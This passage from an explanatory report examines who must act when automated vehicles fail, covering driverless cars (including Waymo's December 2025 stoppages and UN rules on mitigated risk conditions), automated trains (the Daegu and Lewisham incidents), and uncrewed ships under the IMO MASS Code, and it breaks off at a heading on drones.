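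On public roads the rule is harder to apply. Under the UN draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticised, a car would have to wait for a road-safety agent, so one with only a dented door could stand in traffic for a long time. But an exception for minor collisions would bring back Cruise's problem, because the car would have to recognise which collisions are minor. A sensible compromise would be to let the car move only after its sensors, or a person looking through its cameras, have established that nobody is underneath or close by. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the US regulator, NHTSA, has listed post-crash behaviour as a possible chapter of its new voluntary guidance and is taking comments on the topics until the end of July 2027.

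### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and in the streets, and some blocked traffic.

Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. In some cases, though, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm what its sensors detect before it proceeds. The power cut led many cars to send requests at about the same time, so the requests queued up and cars stood waiting. Waymo suspended the service that evening and had its cars pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in groups.

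The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It then began updating its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its coordination with the city.

It is doubtful that the waiting cars were in a minimal risk condition. ISO counts a temporary stop within the operational design domain as normal driving. A car waiting for a remote worker to answer a question has not failed, and it may still be within that domain. In that case, the rules on minimal risk conditions would not apply to it, even if it blocked a junction longer than a broken-down car would have.

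One possible fix is a time limit on requests for remote support. If a request goes unanswered for too long, the car must treat that as a reason for a fallback and find somewhere better to stop. In the UN talks, Britain suggested requirements for cars that expect remote support and do not get it, which could lead to such a rule. In San Francisco, a time limit would have made many cars start looking for parking spaces at once, but that still seems better than leaving them in the junctions.

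The power cut also exposed a problem that no requirement on a single car can solve. Standards mostly consider one vehicle with one fault, when a remote worker is likely to be free to help. When the same event affects hundreds of cars, there are too few remote workers to help them all. GlobalAutoRegs records that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed amending the UN rules to add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures.

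### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The UN did not finish changing the term "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition" until late in drafting the global regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, one of the final proposals still replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

The new term suits a definition that requires only a reduction in risk, but it also moves the UN closer to Smith's attainable condition and does not set the minimum standard that his expected condition would.

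The minimum standard would have to come from the requirements, which mostly don't specify where the car should stop. The guidance text proposed at UNECE also leaves this open. It lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, reaching the nearest parking space and leaving the motorway as possible end states, without ranking them. Under the proposal, how a car reaches its end state would also vary with the system's capabilities, as in Smith's attainable condition.

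This guidance is not yet final, and several other documents on the subject are only proposals from one delegation.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it contributes on stopping places |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Approved in June 2026; Regulation 185 takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless too many countries object | Requires a mitigated risk condition but does not fix the end state |
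| UN guidance and interpretation document | Draft; possible adoption in March 2027 | Gives a stop in the lane as one possible end state |
| SAE's paper on reporting | Working paper, April 2026 | Points out that a stop in an unsafe place need not be reported |
| UK paper on mitigated risk conditions | Working paper, October 2026 | Lists open questions, including the definition itself |

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives the dates for the guidance. Even after adoption, the guidance will explain the regulations without adding obligations. The global regulation doesn't directly bind drivers or manufacturers either. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country in the treaty is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into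 its own rules, or to explain why in writing if it finds it can't.

The regulations do not rank the ways a car can stop, so much will depend on each manufacturer's documented safety argument. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. One approval authority could use that requirement to reject a car that stops in its lane too readily, while another could accept the same car.

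The lack of a minimum standard also affects what regulators will learn from accidents and near misses. Manufacturers must report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition it needed to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the regulation does not require a report when the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur while the car is in that condition. The regulation also does not define an unsafe stopping place.

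This is a practical case of Smith's circularity. If nearly any stop counts as a mitigated risk condition, a car that stops just beyond a blind bend has succeeded, and almost no failures will be reported however badly the cars choose where to stop. A collision there might have to be reported on other grounds, but regulators would miss the earlier warning from cars that stopped in the same place without being hit. Requiring manufacturers to record where each car stops and for how long would fix this with little extra effort, because the cars already have this data.

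The regulations also contain a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic, which could in principle cover a car blocking a junction. The proposed guidance on this requirement, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, deals with ordinary driving and clarifies that a car may join a motorway or wait to turn even if others have to adjust their speed. It doesn't settle how long a stationary car may block a lane before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

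### California's rules

The DMV in California, where both incidents happened, began a package of proposed rule changes in 2025. Companies testing automated cars had to report disengagements, meaning occasions when the automated system was switched off or a test driver took over. They had argued that these reports were full of routine events with no bearing on safety. In its *Statement of reasons for the modified regulatory text*, the DMV supported replacing the reports with ones on system failures that affect the driving. The change should produce more useful data on why cars need a fallback, but a report on the failure alone would not show whether the car then stopped in a sensible place.

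Police may need to direct a driverless lorry off a closed motorway on to a route outside its operational design domain. California DMV's *Initial statement of reasons* (2025) recognises that the lorry may then have to go to a minimal risk condition instead of following the detour. If it stops at the roadblock, it may obstruct the diversion the police are trying to set up.

A separate state law, passed in 2024, deals more directly with cars that are in the way. From July 2026, it allows emergency officials to send a company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. A car that stopped to wait for a remote worker's answer can leave once the answer arrives, but one with a broken driveshaft needs a tow truck.

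## Who must act when an automated train fails?

A failed automated train can usually just brake to a halt because railway signalling keeps other trains away from it, whereas other traffic can hit a car that stops in its lane. Most of the fallback duty on a railway therefore comes after the train has stopped, when someone has to find out why it stopped, decide whether it can move, and look after the passengers until it does.

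### The holder at each grade of automation

Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards for urban railways use the grades of automation. IEC 62290 covers train management and control systems, and a summary by the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2014), lists its grades as 1 to 4. IEC 62267, published as IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), contains safety requirements for driverless trains. It also includes grade 0 and assigns each basic task of running a train to staff or to a technical system.

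| Grade | Who accelerates and brakes | Who watches the track ahead | Who handles an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system | The system | An attendant on board |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system, control-centre staff, or both |

A grade 2 driver sits in the front cab and must stop the train if something is on the track, while a computer does the rest of the driving. At grade 3 the attendant doesn't watch the line and can be anywhere on the train, but still has to deal with a fire, a breakdown or an evacuation.

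The standard is less clear about grade 4. Its definition of unattended operation makes the technical system responsible for every function, but its table of tasks allows control-centre staff to handle emergencies. The table is more realistic, because although a smoke detector can report a fire, a person will probably have to talk to frightened passengers and work with the fire brigade.

IEC calls the standard a generic guideline. The transport authority and the safety regulator decide which risks are tolerable on a particular line and which safeguards it needs, so the grade of automation alone doesn't identify who is legally responsible.

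### The protection system and the controller

On a railway, "control" can mean two things. One is the protection system, the equipment that enforces safe limits. It includes the interlocking, which holds a signal at red until the route ahead is clear, and automatic train protection, which can slow or stop a speeding train without anyone's approval. The EU's railway agency (ERA, 2022) describes automatic train protection as monitoring speed limits in the background, separately from the human or automated driver.

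The other is the human controller, who works in a signal box or control centre and decides what happens after the train has stopped. Controllers can send help, divert other trains, order an evacuation or, under special rules, let a train pass a red signal. The protection system can prevent a train from moving when the line ahead isn't clear, but it cannot determine whether staying still has become more dangerous than moving.

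People sometimes have to override the protection system for that reason, and this carries its own risk. *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a train that lost power near Kentish Town in London in 2011. A rescue train took nearly two hours to couple to it. The driver then overrode a safety system and moved the train to test the coupling while some passengers were climbing out.

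### Why stopping is the default

A stop is normally safe on a railway for several reasons, which build on each other:

1. A train can't steer. Braking is its only way to avoid an obstacle, and a train that brakes will not drift into the path of traffic beside it.
2. The signalling system detects which sections of track contain a train, often by means of electrical circuits in the rails.
3. While a train occupies a section, the interlocking holds the signal behind it at red. It may also require a further stretch of clear track beyond the next signal, called the overlap, in case a train brakes too late.
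4. The brakes are fail-safe, so a loss of power, air pressure or control signal applies them.

Trains depend on signalling because they take so long to stop. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, calculated stopping distances for a Dutch passenger train that they had equipped to run at grade 4. They allowed one second for the system to react and then assumed full braking at 1.1 m/s². With the speed *v* in metres per second, the distance in metres is

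*distance = v × 1 + v² ÷ (2 × 1.1)*

At 34 km/h, this formula gives a stopping distance of about 50 metres, which was also the range at which the train's stereo camera consistently detected a person. At 80 km/h the train needs 247 metres. At 125 km/h, the speed limit of the line used in the trial, the same formula gives about 583 metres. An automated train at that speed could not stop in time for a person its camera had just detected, so its safety depends mainly on keeping people and other trains off the track.

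The Dutch train followed the default when its own equipment failed. A fault in the computer that processed its sensor data, or an error in its estimated position, made it brake fully. It could not move again until the fault cleared.

### Fire in a tunnel

A burning train that stops in a tunnel leaves its passengers in smoke, with little room to walk and a long way from the fire brigade. Railways therefore usually plan for such a train to continue to the next station, where passengers can step out onto a platform. At 60 km/h, a train covers a kilometre in a minute, much faster than passengers could walk it in the dark.

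Keeping a train running during a fire requires more of the train and the staff than stopping it does. Someone or something must detect the fire before the train stops, the train must still have power, and the controller must clear the line ahead. A grade 4 train has no attendant to find the fire or calm the passengers, so the system and the control centre must do both.

Passengers may also stop the plan from working. On 31 May 2025, a fire broke out on a Line 5 train in Seoul. Daum's *‘Near repeat’ of Daegu disaster averted in Seoul subway fire* (2025) reported that passengers opened the doors with the emergency levers and escaped through the tunnel to a nearby station. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun credited their quick response and the train's nonflammable interior with limiting the damage.

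### The Daegu metro fire of 2003

Koreans compared the Seoul fire with one in Daegu on 18 February 2003. An arsonist lit about four litres of flammable liquid in the first coach of train 1079 just before it reached Jungangno station. Hong's *The progress and controlling Situation of Daegu Subway Fire Disaster* reconstructs the sequence of events from official records and field research.

| Time | Event |
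|---|---|
| 9:52:55 | Train 1079 stops at the station and passengers start to leave |
| 9:53 | A fire alarm appears on a monitor, but staff ignore it because false alarms are common |
| 9:55 | Subway staff report the fire to train control |
| 9:55 to 9:57 | Train 1080 sets off from Daegu station towards the fire |
| 9:58 | The driver of train 1080, now beside the burning train, reports an emergency |
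| 9:59 | The fire spreads to train 1080, and its contact with control ends |
| 10:02 | The driver of train 1080 removes its master key |
| 13:38 | Firefighters put out the fire |

The fire killed 192 people, 142 of them inside the trains. Hong counted 148 injured, and Kyunghyang Shinmun gives 151.

Train 1079 was already in the right place for an evacuation. The worst decision was to let train 1080 enter the same station, where it caught fire. According to radio transcripts reported by the Los Angeles Times (2003), controllers warned its driver about the fire and told him to enter carefully. They could have held the train at Daegu station instead. By Hong's timeline, it left there no earlier than 9:55:35, so if staff had passed on the 9:53 alarm at once, there would have been more than two minutes to stop it from leaving.

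After train 1080 stopped, it could not continue to the next station because the power was off. *This Month in Korean History* (2026) attributes this to an automatic fire detection system that cut power to both trains. Cutting power may make sense for a burning train, but here it also trapped train 1080 beside the fire. The system acted without human approval, and the controllers could no longer move the train away.

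The driver told his passengers three times to stay seated while he asked control what to do. When he left, he took the master key, and removing it closed the doors. Some passengers escaped through doors that people had opened by hand, but many could not get out. The Korea Herald's *In 2003's Daegu, disaster plays out underground* adds that he had been following an instruction to take the key. A court still sentenced him to five years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Control-centre employees were also punished, as was the driver of train 1079, who had tried to put out the fire and checked that his passengers were out but had not reported the fire to control.

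Of the five parts of the fallback duty, noticing failed first, because staff dismissed a working alarm. The controllers then made the wrong decision about the second train, and nobody looked after its passengers properly once it had stopped. This last failure mattered more because people tend to wait for instructions. In Hong's survey of survivors, fewer than 30% had tried to escape as soon as they recognised the fire.

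Daegu is relevant to grade 4 even though both trains had drivers, because several of the worst mistakes happened in the control centre, and a driverless train depends on its control centre even more.

### The stranded trains at Lewisham in 2018

On 2 March 2018, ice on the conductor rail, which supplies electricity, kept a train from pulling away properly from platform 4 at Lewisham station in south-east London. The train behind it stopped at a red signal at 17:37, about ten metres short of the platform. The interlocking was working correctly, but it could not clear the signal until the first train, which was barely moving, had passed the overlap, the safety margin of track beyond the signal.

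The second train blocked one junction and the train behind it blocked another. RAIB found that ten trains had stopped within 18 minutes, only one of them at a platform. Many passengers on the second train were standing, and it had no toilets.

At 18:41, after 63 minutes, a passenger on that train opened a door with the emergency handle and climbed down on to the track. The conductor rail was live, and another train had passed the same door two minutes earlier. Staff switched off the power nearby about three minutes after the driver's emergency call, and other passengers may have followed by then. More than 30 people left the train in this way, and passengers eventually got out of at least five trains. Staff could not safely restore the power with people on the track, so most of the trains stood for around four and a half hours. Nobody was seriously injured.

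The signalling staff could have ended the stop much earlier. Since December 2012 the rule book had let them authorise a driver to pass a red signal and enter an occupied section to reach a platform. At 18:10 the station staff told the signaller that platform 4 was clear. The shift manager could have approved the movement on his own authority. However, the signalling staff took more than 62 minutes to decide to use the rule, and the first passenger got out before they could apply it.

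RAIB gives several reasons for the delay:

- The staff kept expecting the first train to move far enough, because its driver's reports suggested slow progress.
- They rarely used or practised the emergency rule, and lacked confidence in it.
- The shift manager's early calls to the control centre went to people who managed train services. The controller responsible for incidents did not learn of the problem for 38 minutes.
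- The control-room display used its most severe colour for any train more than 20 minutes late. The first train had started its journey 67 minutes late, so its colour could not change as the situation got worse.

The railway's guidance suggested treating a train as stranded if it was unlikely to move within 10 to 15 minutes, and the train company expected the control centre to decide within 15 minutes. But nobody declared any of the trains stranded. The signallers' procedures did not define who had to recognise the problem, so everyone involved could assume that someone else would do so or that the train was about to move.

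At Lewisham, the stop itself succeeded, but the staff failed to notice in time that it had become an emergency, so they were late in deciding to end it and in getting help to the passengers. The same thing has happened elsewhere. RAIB's *Summary of Learning 4* (2020) warns that control rooms, expecting a train to move in a few moments, can delay acting until passengers start letting themselves out.

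A fixed deadline would help with this. For example, the controller could be required, after 15 minutes, to declare the train stranded or record a reason for waiting. Another remedy is to choose better stopping places before the disruption spreads. RAIB noted that London Underground normally holds trains in platforms when one ahead stops unexpectedly, and suggested that the main-line railway consider something similar. In a later letter (Stewart, 2022, *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic*), Britain's rail regulator recorded the last three of the report's five recommendations as implemented.

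Evacuating passengers quickly on to the track is not always safe. At Peckham Rye in 2017, a train stopped 30 metres short of a platform, and staff helped about 80 passengers climb down very close to a live conductor rail before a manager realised what was happening and stopped the evacuation.

The first passenger to climb down at Lewisham left a train that had a driver, and none of the trains there was testing driverless operation. The driver made regular announcements, but he had little to tell the passengers and had to stay in the cab to use the radio. If the trains were grade 4, the control centre would have to make those announcements, perhaps to ten trains at once.

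### Remote driving as a fallback on main lines

IEC 62267 does not normally apply to intercity and main-line trains, which share their tracks with other services and often run through open country. Braakman and colleagues report that a common European standard for grade 4 on such lines is still at an early stage. Several projects are testing remote driving as a fallback, so that a person in an operations centre can move a failed train without travelling to it.

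Between June and September 2025, the Dutch grade 4 train made 49 automated runs, covering about 392 kilometres, between Hengelo and Enschede on a line with ordinary traffic. It carried no passengers, and a safety driver was always on board. In tests of the fallback, a remote driver in Utrecht stopped the train, switched it to remote driving and continued the journey. This also worked after the train had braked by itself because it no longer met the conditions for automated running. The train was at a standstill during the handover, so the remote driver did not have to take over a moving vehicle within seconds, whereas the user of a level 3 car may have to.

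These results do not yet show that a remote driver can replace someone on board, because the trial excluded the handling of most failures. When the train lost track of its position or could not restart after a station stop, the safety driver drove it manually.

An earlier part of the programme tested remote driving without the grade 4 system. Europe's Rail's *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) describes 92 runs on the same eight-kilometre route, controlled from about 120 kilometres away. That trial also needed a local driver, partly because the remote centre had no safety voice link to the signaller. In *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026) regard such a link as essential and say that a railway should not remove the driver unless a responsible remote operator always receives and answers emergency calls.

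The proposed fallback depends on the kind of train. An empty passenger train that fails while moving between a station and a yard could go to the nearest station or depot, where local staff would take over. A freight train could run at reduced speed to the next depot, which would also clear the line. One supervisor could watch several automated trains, but each train under remote control would need its own driver. An operator could therefore run short of remote drivers if many trains stopped at once, as at Lewisham.

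Funke and colleagues also want a train under remote control to apply its emergency brake automatically if it detects a lost link. This is sensible on open track, because the remote driver could no longer stop the train. In a tunnel fire, however, it would stop the train where it should keep moving, and the remote driver could not get it moving again. Remote driving can replace a failed automated system only while the connection works. If the connection fails too, the railway still needs a train that can continue by itself, or someone who can reach it quickly.

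German trials are similarly cautious. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the country's rail digitalisation programme, limits its driverless yard and stabling runs to 40 km/h and carries no passengers on them. *ARTE* (Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann) describes a diesel train that a remote operator controlled from a tablet on lines without the European Train Control System.

Germany is also still drafting its legal rules. In July 2026 the national railway company, Deutsche Bahn (2026), welcomed a proposed legal framework for fully automated trains in the country's railway operating rules, but objected to a requirement that operators prove "at least equal safety". To meet that test, an operator would presumably have to show that passengers on a stranded train would be no worse off without a driver. The Dutch and German trials provide little evidence on this so far because their driverless trains carried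 no passengers.

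## Who must act when an uncrewed ship fails?

A ship that shuts down its engines keeps drifting with the wind and current. No equivalent of railway signalling keeps other ships away, and a tug may take hours to arrive. A rule that only requires a failed vehicle to halt, like the rules for cars, is therefore not enough for a ship. Someone must also decide where the ship can wait and for how long.

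The main international text is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It covers cargo ships on which software or people ashore do work that a crew would normally do on board. It applies to each such function separately, so some of these ships will still have a crew. IMO adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July (IMO, 2026). It is voluntary for now, and its provisions describe what ships and companies "should" do. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

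### From normal operation to a contingency plan

In the Code, an operational design domain applies to a single system, such as the one that avoids collisions. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes what it can and cannot safely do. The envelope includes the area where the ship may sail, the weather and traffic it can handle, its communications coverage, and how people and software divide the work.

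A design domain covers the system's own condition as well as its surroundings. SAE treats a failure and a departure from the design domain as separate triggers for a fallback, but on a ship a failed component may itself take the system out of its domain.

The ship can often carry on when this happens. Suppose fog blinds the cameras of a ship that also has radar. The camera system has left its design domain, but if the envelope allows the ship to sail slowly on radar alone, the ship is only in a degraded state. The IMO counts a degraded state as normal operation. The ship needs a fallback state only when it can no longer stay within its envelope.

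| Condition | Where the ship is | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Inside its operational envelope | The voyage continues |
| Degraded state | Still inside the envelope, but with a system outside its design domain | The voyage continues, perhaps with restrictions |
| Fallback state | Outside the envelope, in a state planned in advance | The ship avoids harm until it can return to normal operation |
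| Contingency plan | Outside the envelope and beyond any planned fallback state | People and systems follow the emergency plan |
| Unsafe state | Outside the envelope and not in a fallback state | Someone or something must correct it before it causes an accident |

The unsafe state is the condition that the steps in the sequence should prevent, not a step itself. If they don't prevent it, the response is a contingency plan. A diagram annexed to the Code shows how the envelope, the design domains, the fallback states and the contingency plans relate, and its title does not include the unsafe state.

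The definitions leave a gap between when a ship leaves its envelope and when it reaches its fallback state. If the fallback state is to lie at anchor and the anchorage is two miles away, the ship is in neither while it travels there. Under a strict reading, it is in an unsafe state even though it is following its approved plan.

An earlier proposal handled a long wait differently. *Comments on document MSC 109/5* (2024), from the Republic of Korea and the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents shipowners, suggested a yellow "fallback state" and a red "accident state". A ship would have entered the accident state if it could not return to its envelope despite its fallback response, so a ship lying safely at anchor with a broken engine might have been classed as being in the accident state. The adopted Code allows such a ship to stay in its fallback state until help comes,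 which seems more sensible.

The Code is not entirely consistent in its use of "fallback state". Its chapter on system design describes a fallback state as continuing to operate "at a reduced performance level", which sounds more like a degraded state. The formal definition is clearer, and the approval documents follow it.

### Entering, staying and recovering

Under the Code, a fallback response covers entering a fallback state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it. This is broader than SAE's fallback, which ends when the vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition. The same three stages could describe a fallback for software.

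The conditions for entering each fallback state must be set in advance, and the response must be testable. A record attached to the ship's safety certificate lists the fallback states, the conditions for entering them and the order in which the ship should try them. After an incident, an investigator can compare this record with what the ship did. The ship should alert its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, or when it needs to enter one but can't.

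To stay in a fallback state, the ship needs enough electrical power and working machinery, even when its connection to shore is poor or absent. The system that monitors its stability must also keep running. A fallback state should not involve an intolerable risk or let the situation get worse. Under the Code, the risk includes danger to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment.

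Recovery means returning to the envelope and normal operation. The Code gives no general rule on who must approve this, whereas UN Regulation 157 requires a person's input before a stopped car may drive off. The Code is stricter about security breaches. If attackers have compromised a remote operations centre (the place ashore from which people run the ship), the ship should not reconnect to it until someone has confirmed that the centre is secure.

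Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available "at any time during normal operations". A ship that can anchor near the coast and drift in the open ocean has two fallback states, but it may have only one at any given place. The designers therefore have to check every stretch of the voyage. They also have to check what each state depends on, because two states that need the same engine would both be lost if it failed.

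### The master, the remote operators and the ship

The Code requires every ship to have a human master in every mode of operation. The master is responsible for safe operation at all times and should have the means to intervene. If anyone is on board, the master should be too; otherwise the master may work from a remote operations centre. Several masters can share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

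The remote operators working with the master should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the automated functions. In practice, this duty depends on two chapters of technical requirements.

The chapter on navigation requires a way to override the automated system from any place where the ship's navigation can be controlled. The override should be simple to use, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate. If the navigation system fails, there should be another safe way to operate the ship. Operators should also have "ample time" to understand the situation, but the Code gives no figure comparable to the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157.

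The chapter on connectivity requires the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure. When capacity does fall, the most important data should be sent first. If the connection becomes too weak or is lost, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. Losing the connection to the remote operator, known as a lost link, is also a central problem for drones.

A further chapter, on remote operations, allows only one place to control the ship at a time. The ship and the remote centre should both show which place has control. This prevents conflicting orders, but if a remote centre fails, someone has to transfer control to another centre without a gap.

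| Situation | Who is responsible | Who can carry out the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | The master on board | The crew, remote operators or the ship's systems |
| Nobody on board, link working | The master ashore | Remote operators or the ship's systems |
| Nobody on board, link lost | The master ashore | The ship's systems |

A cyberattack can cause the situation in the last row. The Code requires a separate mechanism for cutting off a compromised remote centre. The ship then enters a fallback state or accepts control from another location. It may therefore have to reject commands from the centre where its master works.

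One remote centre may run several ships, and the Code sets no maximum. An approval based on one ship may need a new review when the centre adds a second. An abnormal situation affecting more than one ship should count as an alarm. But if a centre loses power, all of its ships may need a fallback at the same time, much as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. DNV GL (2020) had already listed supervision capacity and a fleet's ability to reach its fallback states as matters to control.

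### How DNV and EMSA assess a fallback state

DNV (formerly DNV GL) is a classification society, an organisation that sets technical standards for ships and checks whether they comply. Its certification scheme for autonomous and remotely operated ships took effect in January 2025. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the scheme also covers the remote centre and its connection to the ship.

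DNV's older term for a fallback state was "minimum risk condition". An earlier study for EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, used the term for three imaginary ships: a small passenger ship, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going one. It described when each would pass from normal operation to an abnormal state, and from there to a minimum risk condition.

EMSA then hired DNV to develop a method that national authorities could use when approving early designs. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) replaced "minimum risk condition" with "fallback state" but kept the definition.

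The analysts using RBAT take one function at a time, such as adjusting the ship's speed, and ask what could happen if it failed. They then judge the risk from three things:

- how often the ship is near a hazard, such as other traffic or shallow water;
- how bad the worst credible accident would be;
- how many independent measures could prevent it.

Built-in fault detection and recovery is rated "Moderate" at most for effectiveness. One independent measure that works whatever the cause of the failure raises the rating to "Medium", two raise it to "High", and three to "Very high". The method does not estimate how often software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate this for design errors.

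Each measure must be independent of the controller that has already failed. A second measure must deal with the original problem, on the assumption that the first never worked. The analysts may count only as many responses as there are independent ways to detect the problem. If a remote operator has five ways to stop a ship but can notice the danger only through a single camera, the analysts may count at most one of the five.

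Kvinnesland and colleagues also distinguish active supervision, in which a person watches continuously, from passive supervision, in which the person waits for an alarm. A passive supervisor has to work out what has happened before acting, so passive supervision suits problems that develop slowly. It fails if no alarm sounds. Choosing it often lowers the effectiveness rating by one level.

In one of their examples, the duty falls first on the remote operator and then on the ship's navigation system. If the electronic chart warns that the ship may run aground, the operator should steer away or make the ship hold its position. If the operator doesn't react within a set time, the navigation system holds the ship's position. This resembles the rule for a level 3 car, where the system acts if the person doesn't.

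RBAT fills a gap in the Code, which requires independent fallback states but gives no method for testing their independence. RBAT's weakness is that it mostly counts measures. Analysts should record how long each state can last and what weather it can withstand, but a state that stays safe for 40 minutes can raise the rating as much as one that stays safe for two days.

### A cargo ship near a busy strait

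The following example, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. It resembles one of DNV's test cases for the method, a group of three uncrewed cargo ships under remote supervision.

A cargo ship with nobody on board is approaching a strait. A busy traffic lane lies 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km) downwind. A bank shallow enough to anchor on starts 1 nautical mile away, between the ship and the lane. The ship has two propulsion controllers, and its envelope allows it to sail slowly with only one.

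1. The first controller fails. The ship is in a degraded state and sails on.
2. The second controller fails, and the ship can no longer manoeuvre. It has left its envelope and needs a fallback state. A remote operator can still try the backup controls or order the ship to anchor.
3. The link fails. Nobody ashore can do anything directly, so the ship has to complete the fallback itself.

Designers might consider four fallback states for such a ship.

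| Fallback state | What it needs | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Open water | The ship will reach traffic, shallows or a structure before help arrives |
| Anchoring | Suitable depth and seabed, and a way to release the anchor | The anchor drags, or the ship lies in the path of traffic |
| Holding position | Working thrusters, a reliable position and energy | Wind or current overpowers the thrusters, or energy runs low |
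| Slow steaming | Propulsion, steering and collision avoidance | Traffic becomes too dense, or the ship runs out of safe water |

A ship that has lost propulsion cannot fall back on holding its position or steaming slowly. Ships that hold position automatically do so "exclusively by means of thruster force", according to *MSC/Circ.645*, IMO's guidelines on such ships.

That leaves drifting and anchoring. At a drifting speed of 1.5 knots (nautical miles per hour), the ship reaches the bank, 1 nautical mile away, after 40 minutes and the traffic lane, 1.5 nautical miles away, after 60. It therefore has to drift for 40 minutes and then anchor within the next 20. If the wind rises and the ship drifts at 2.5 knots, it reaches the bank after 24 minutes and the lane after 36, leaving only 12 minutes to anchor.

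In either case, a tug three hours away would arrive too late to help. Drifting would be a good fallback state in the open ocean, where the nearest hazard might be a day away, but here it would carry the ship to the bank. Kvinnesland and colleagues similarly treat drifting with idle thrusters as a temporary state that usually requires the remote operator to act soon.

After the link fails, the ship's software has to decide when to anchor. The Code provides for this by requiring anchoring equipment that can work "autonomously or remotely" during fallback states. The software also needs power, the ship's position and a depth reading, and the fault that disabled the propulsion controllers may have cut off some of these too.

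A network storm, in which a flood of data overloads the ship's internal network, could cause all three failures. Kvinnesland and colleagues give this as a possible example of a fault that both creates a problem and blocks the responses to it. On paper, a ship with three measures (remote control through each of two backup controllers, and anchoring) would have a "Very high" rating. If the storm cuts off both backups, only anchoring counts, and the rating falls to "Medium". If the anchor's controls use the same network, the rating falls to "Moderate" at best.

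If the anchor holds, the ship is in a fallback state and can wait there for a tug. If the anchor drags and the ship moves towards the lane, the ship is beyond its planned fallback states, and the contingency plan applies. The Code requires emergency towing gear that can be deployed remotely or by the ship itself when there is no other quick way to deploy it. Someone must also warn other ships, which the remote centre could do by contacting the coastal traffic service.

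If the link alone had failed, the best response could be to hold position in a quiet area, giving people ashore time to restore the connection. This, too, has a time limit. DNV GL's *Safe termination of DP operations using battery hybrid DP systems* examines how long a ship needs to end such position-keeping safely. For example, if the battery lasts 60 minutes and reaching the anchorage takes 25, the ship must leave within 35 minutes.

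In open water, slow steaming could be better than holding position, because the ship stays easy to steer and continues to avoid other ships. It would be a poor choice when the route leads into the strait, because the ship would be heading for the heaviest traffic with nobody able to intervene.

A cautious authority would probably not approve this ship's route. Before the failures, the ship seemed to have several fallback states, but for the first 40 minutes without propulsion it had only one, which carried it towards the traffic. The company could choose a route farther from the lane, hire an escort tug, or put the second propulsion controller on a separate network.

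### Can a master ashore be responsible?

The master of this ship is responsible for it throughout but cannot control it after the link fails. This seems unfair to the master and may also be unsafe, since a master who cannot act cannot help the ships nearby.

The Code mostly requires people to act earlier. The master must approve a voyage plan before the navigation system may use it. The ship's designers must plan its fallback states, assess their risks and be able to test them. Remote operators may be given only duties that they can perform safely and effectively from ashore. The master in the example can therefore fairly be held responsible for approving a route so close to the lane, or for continuing towards the strait after the first controller failed.

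This is a reasonable answer for decisions that the master could make, but less so for a hidden software error that keeps the anchor from dropping. The Code says that organisations that develop, deploy or operate software should be accountable for it, but does not explain how to divide the blame between them and the master. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is clearer because it makes a company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves.

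The requirement that operators "always" be able to take over is also impossible to meet literally, because the Code has provisions for times when they can't. It makes more sense as a duty to be ready whenever the link works and to keep the ship where its own fallback will be enough if the link fails.

If the engine fails, a crew on board could release the anchor by hand, call nearby ships by radio and help a tug attach a line, though having a master on board would not necessarily make the engine easier to restart. The Code aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, so an uncrewed ship needs another way to do each of these.

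IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary Code before writing the binding one, and scheduled a working group on this for December 2026. Records of how often a lost link coincides with another serious failure would be useful. If this is rare, the master can usually still intervene when something breaks, but if one fault often causes both, the binding code will need stricter rules on what the ship can do alone.

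## Who must act when a drone fails?

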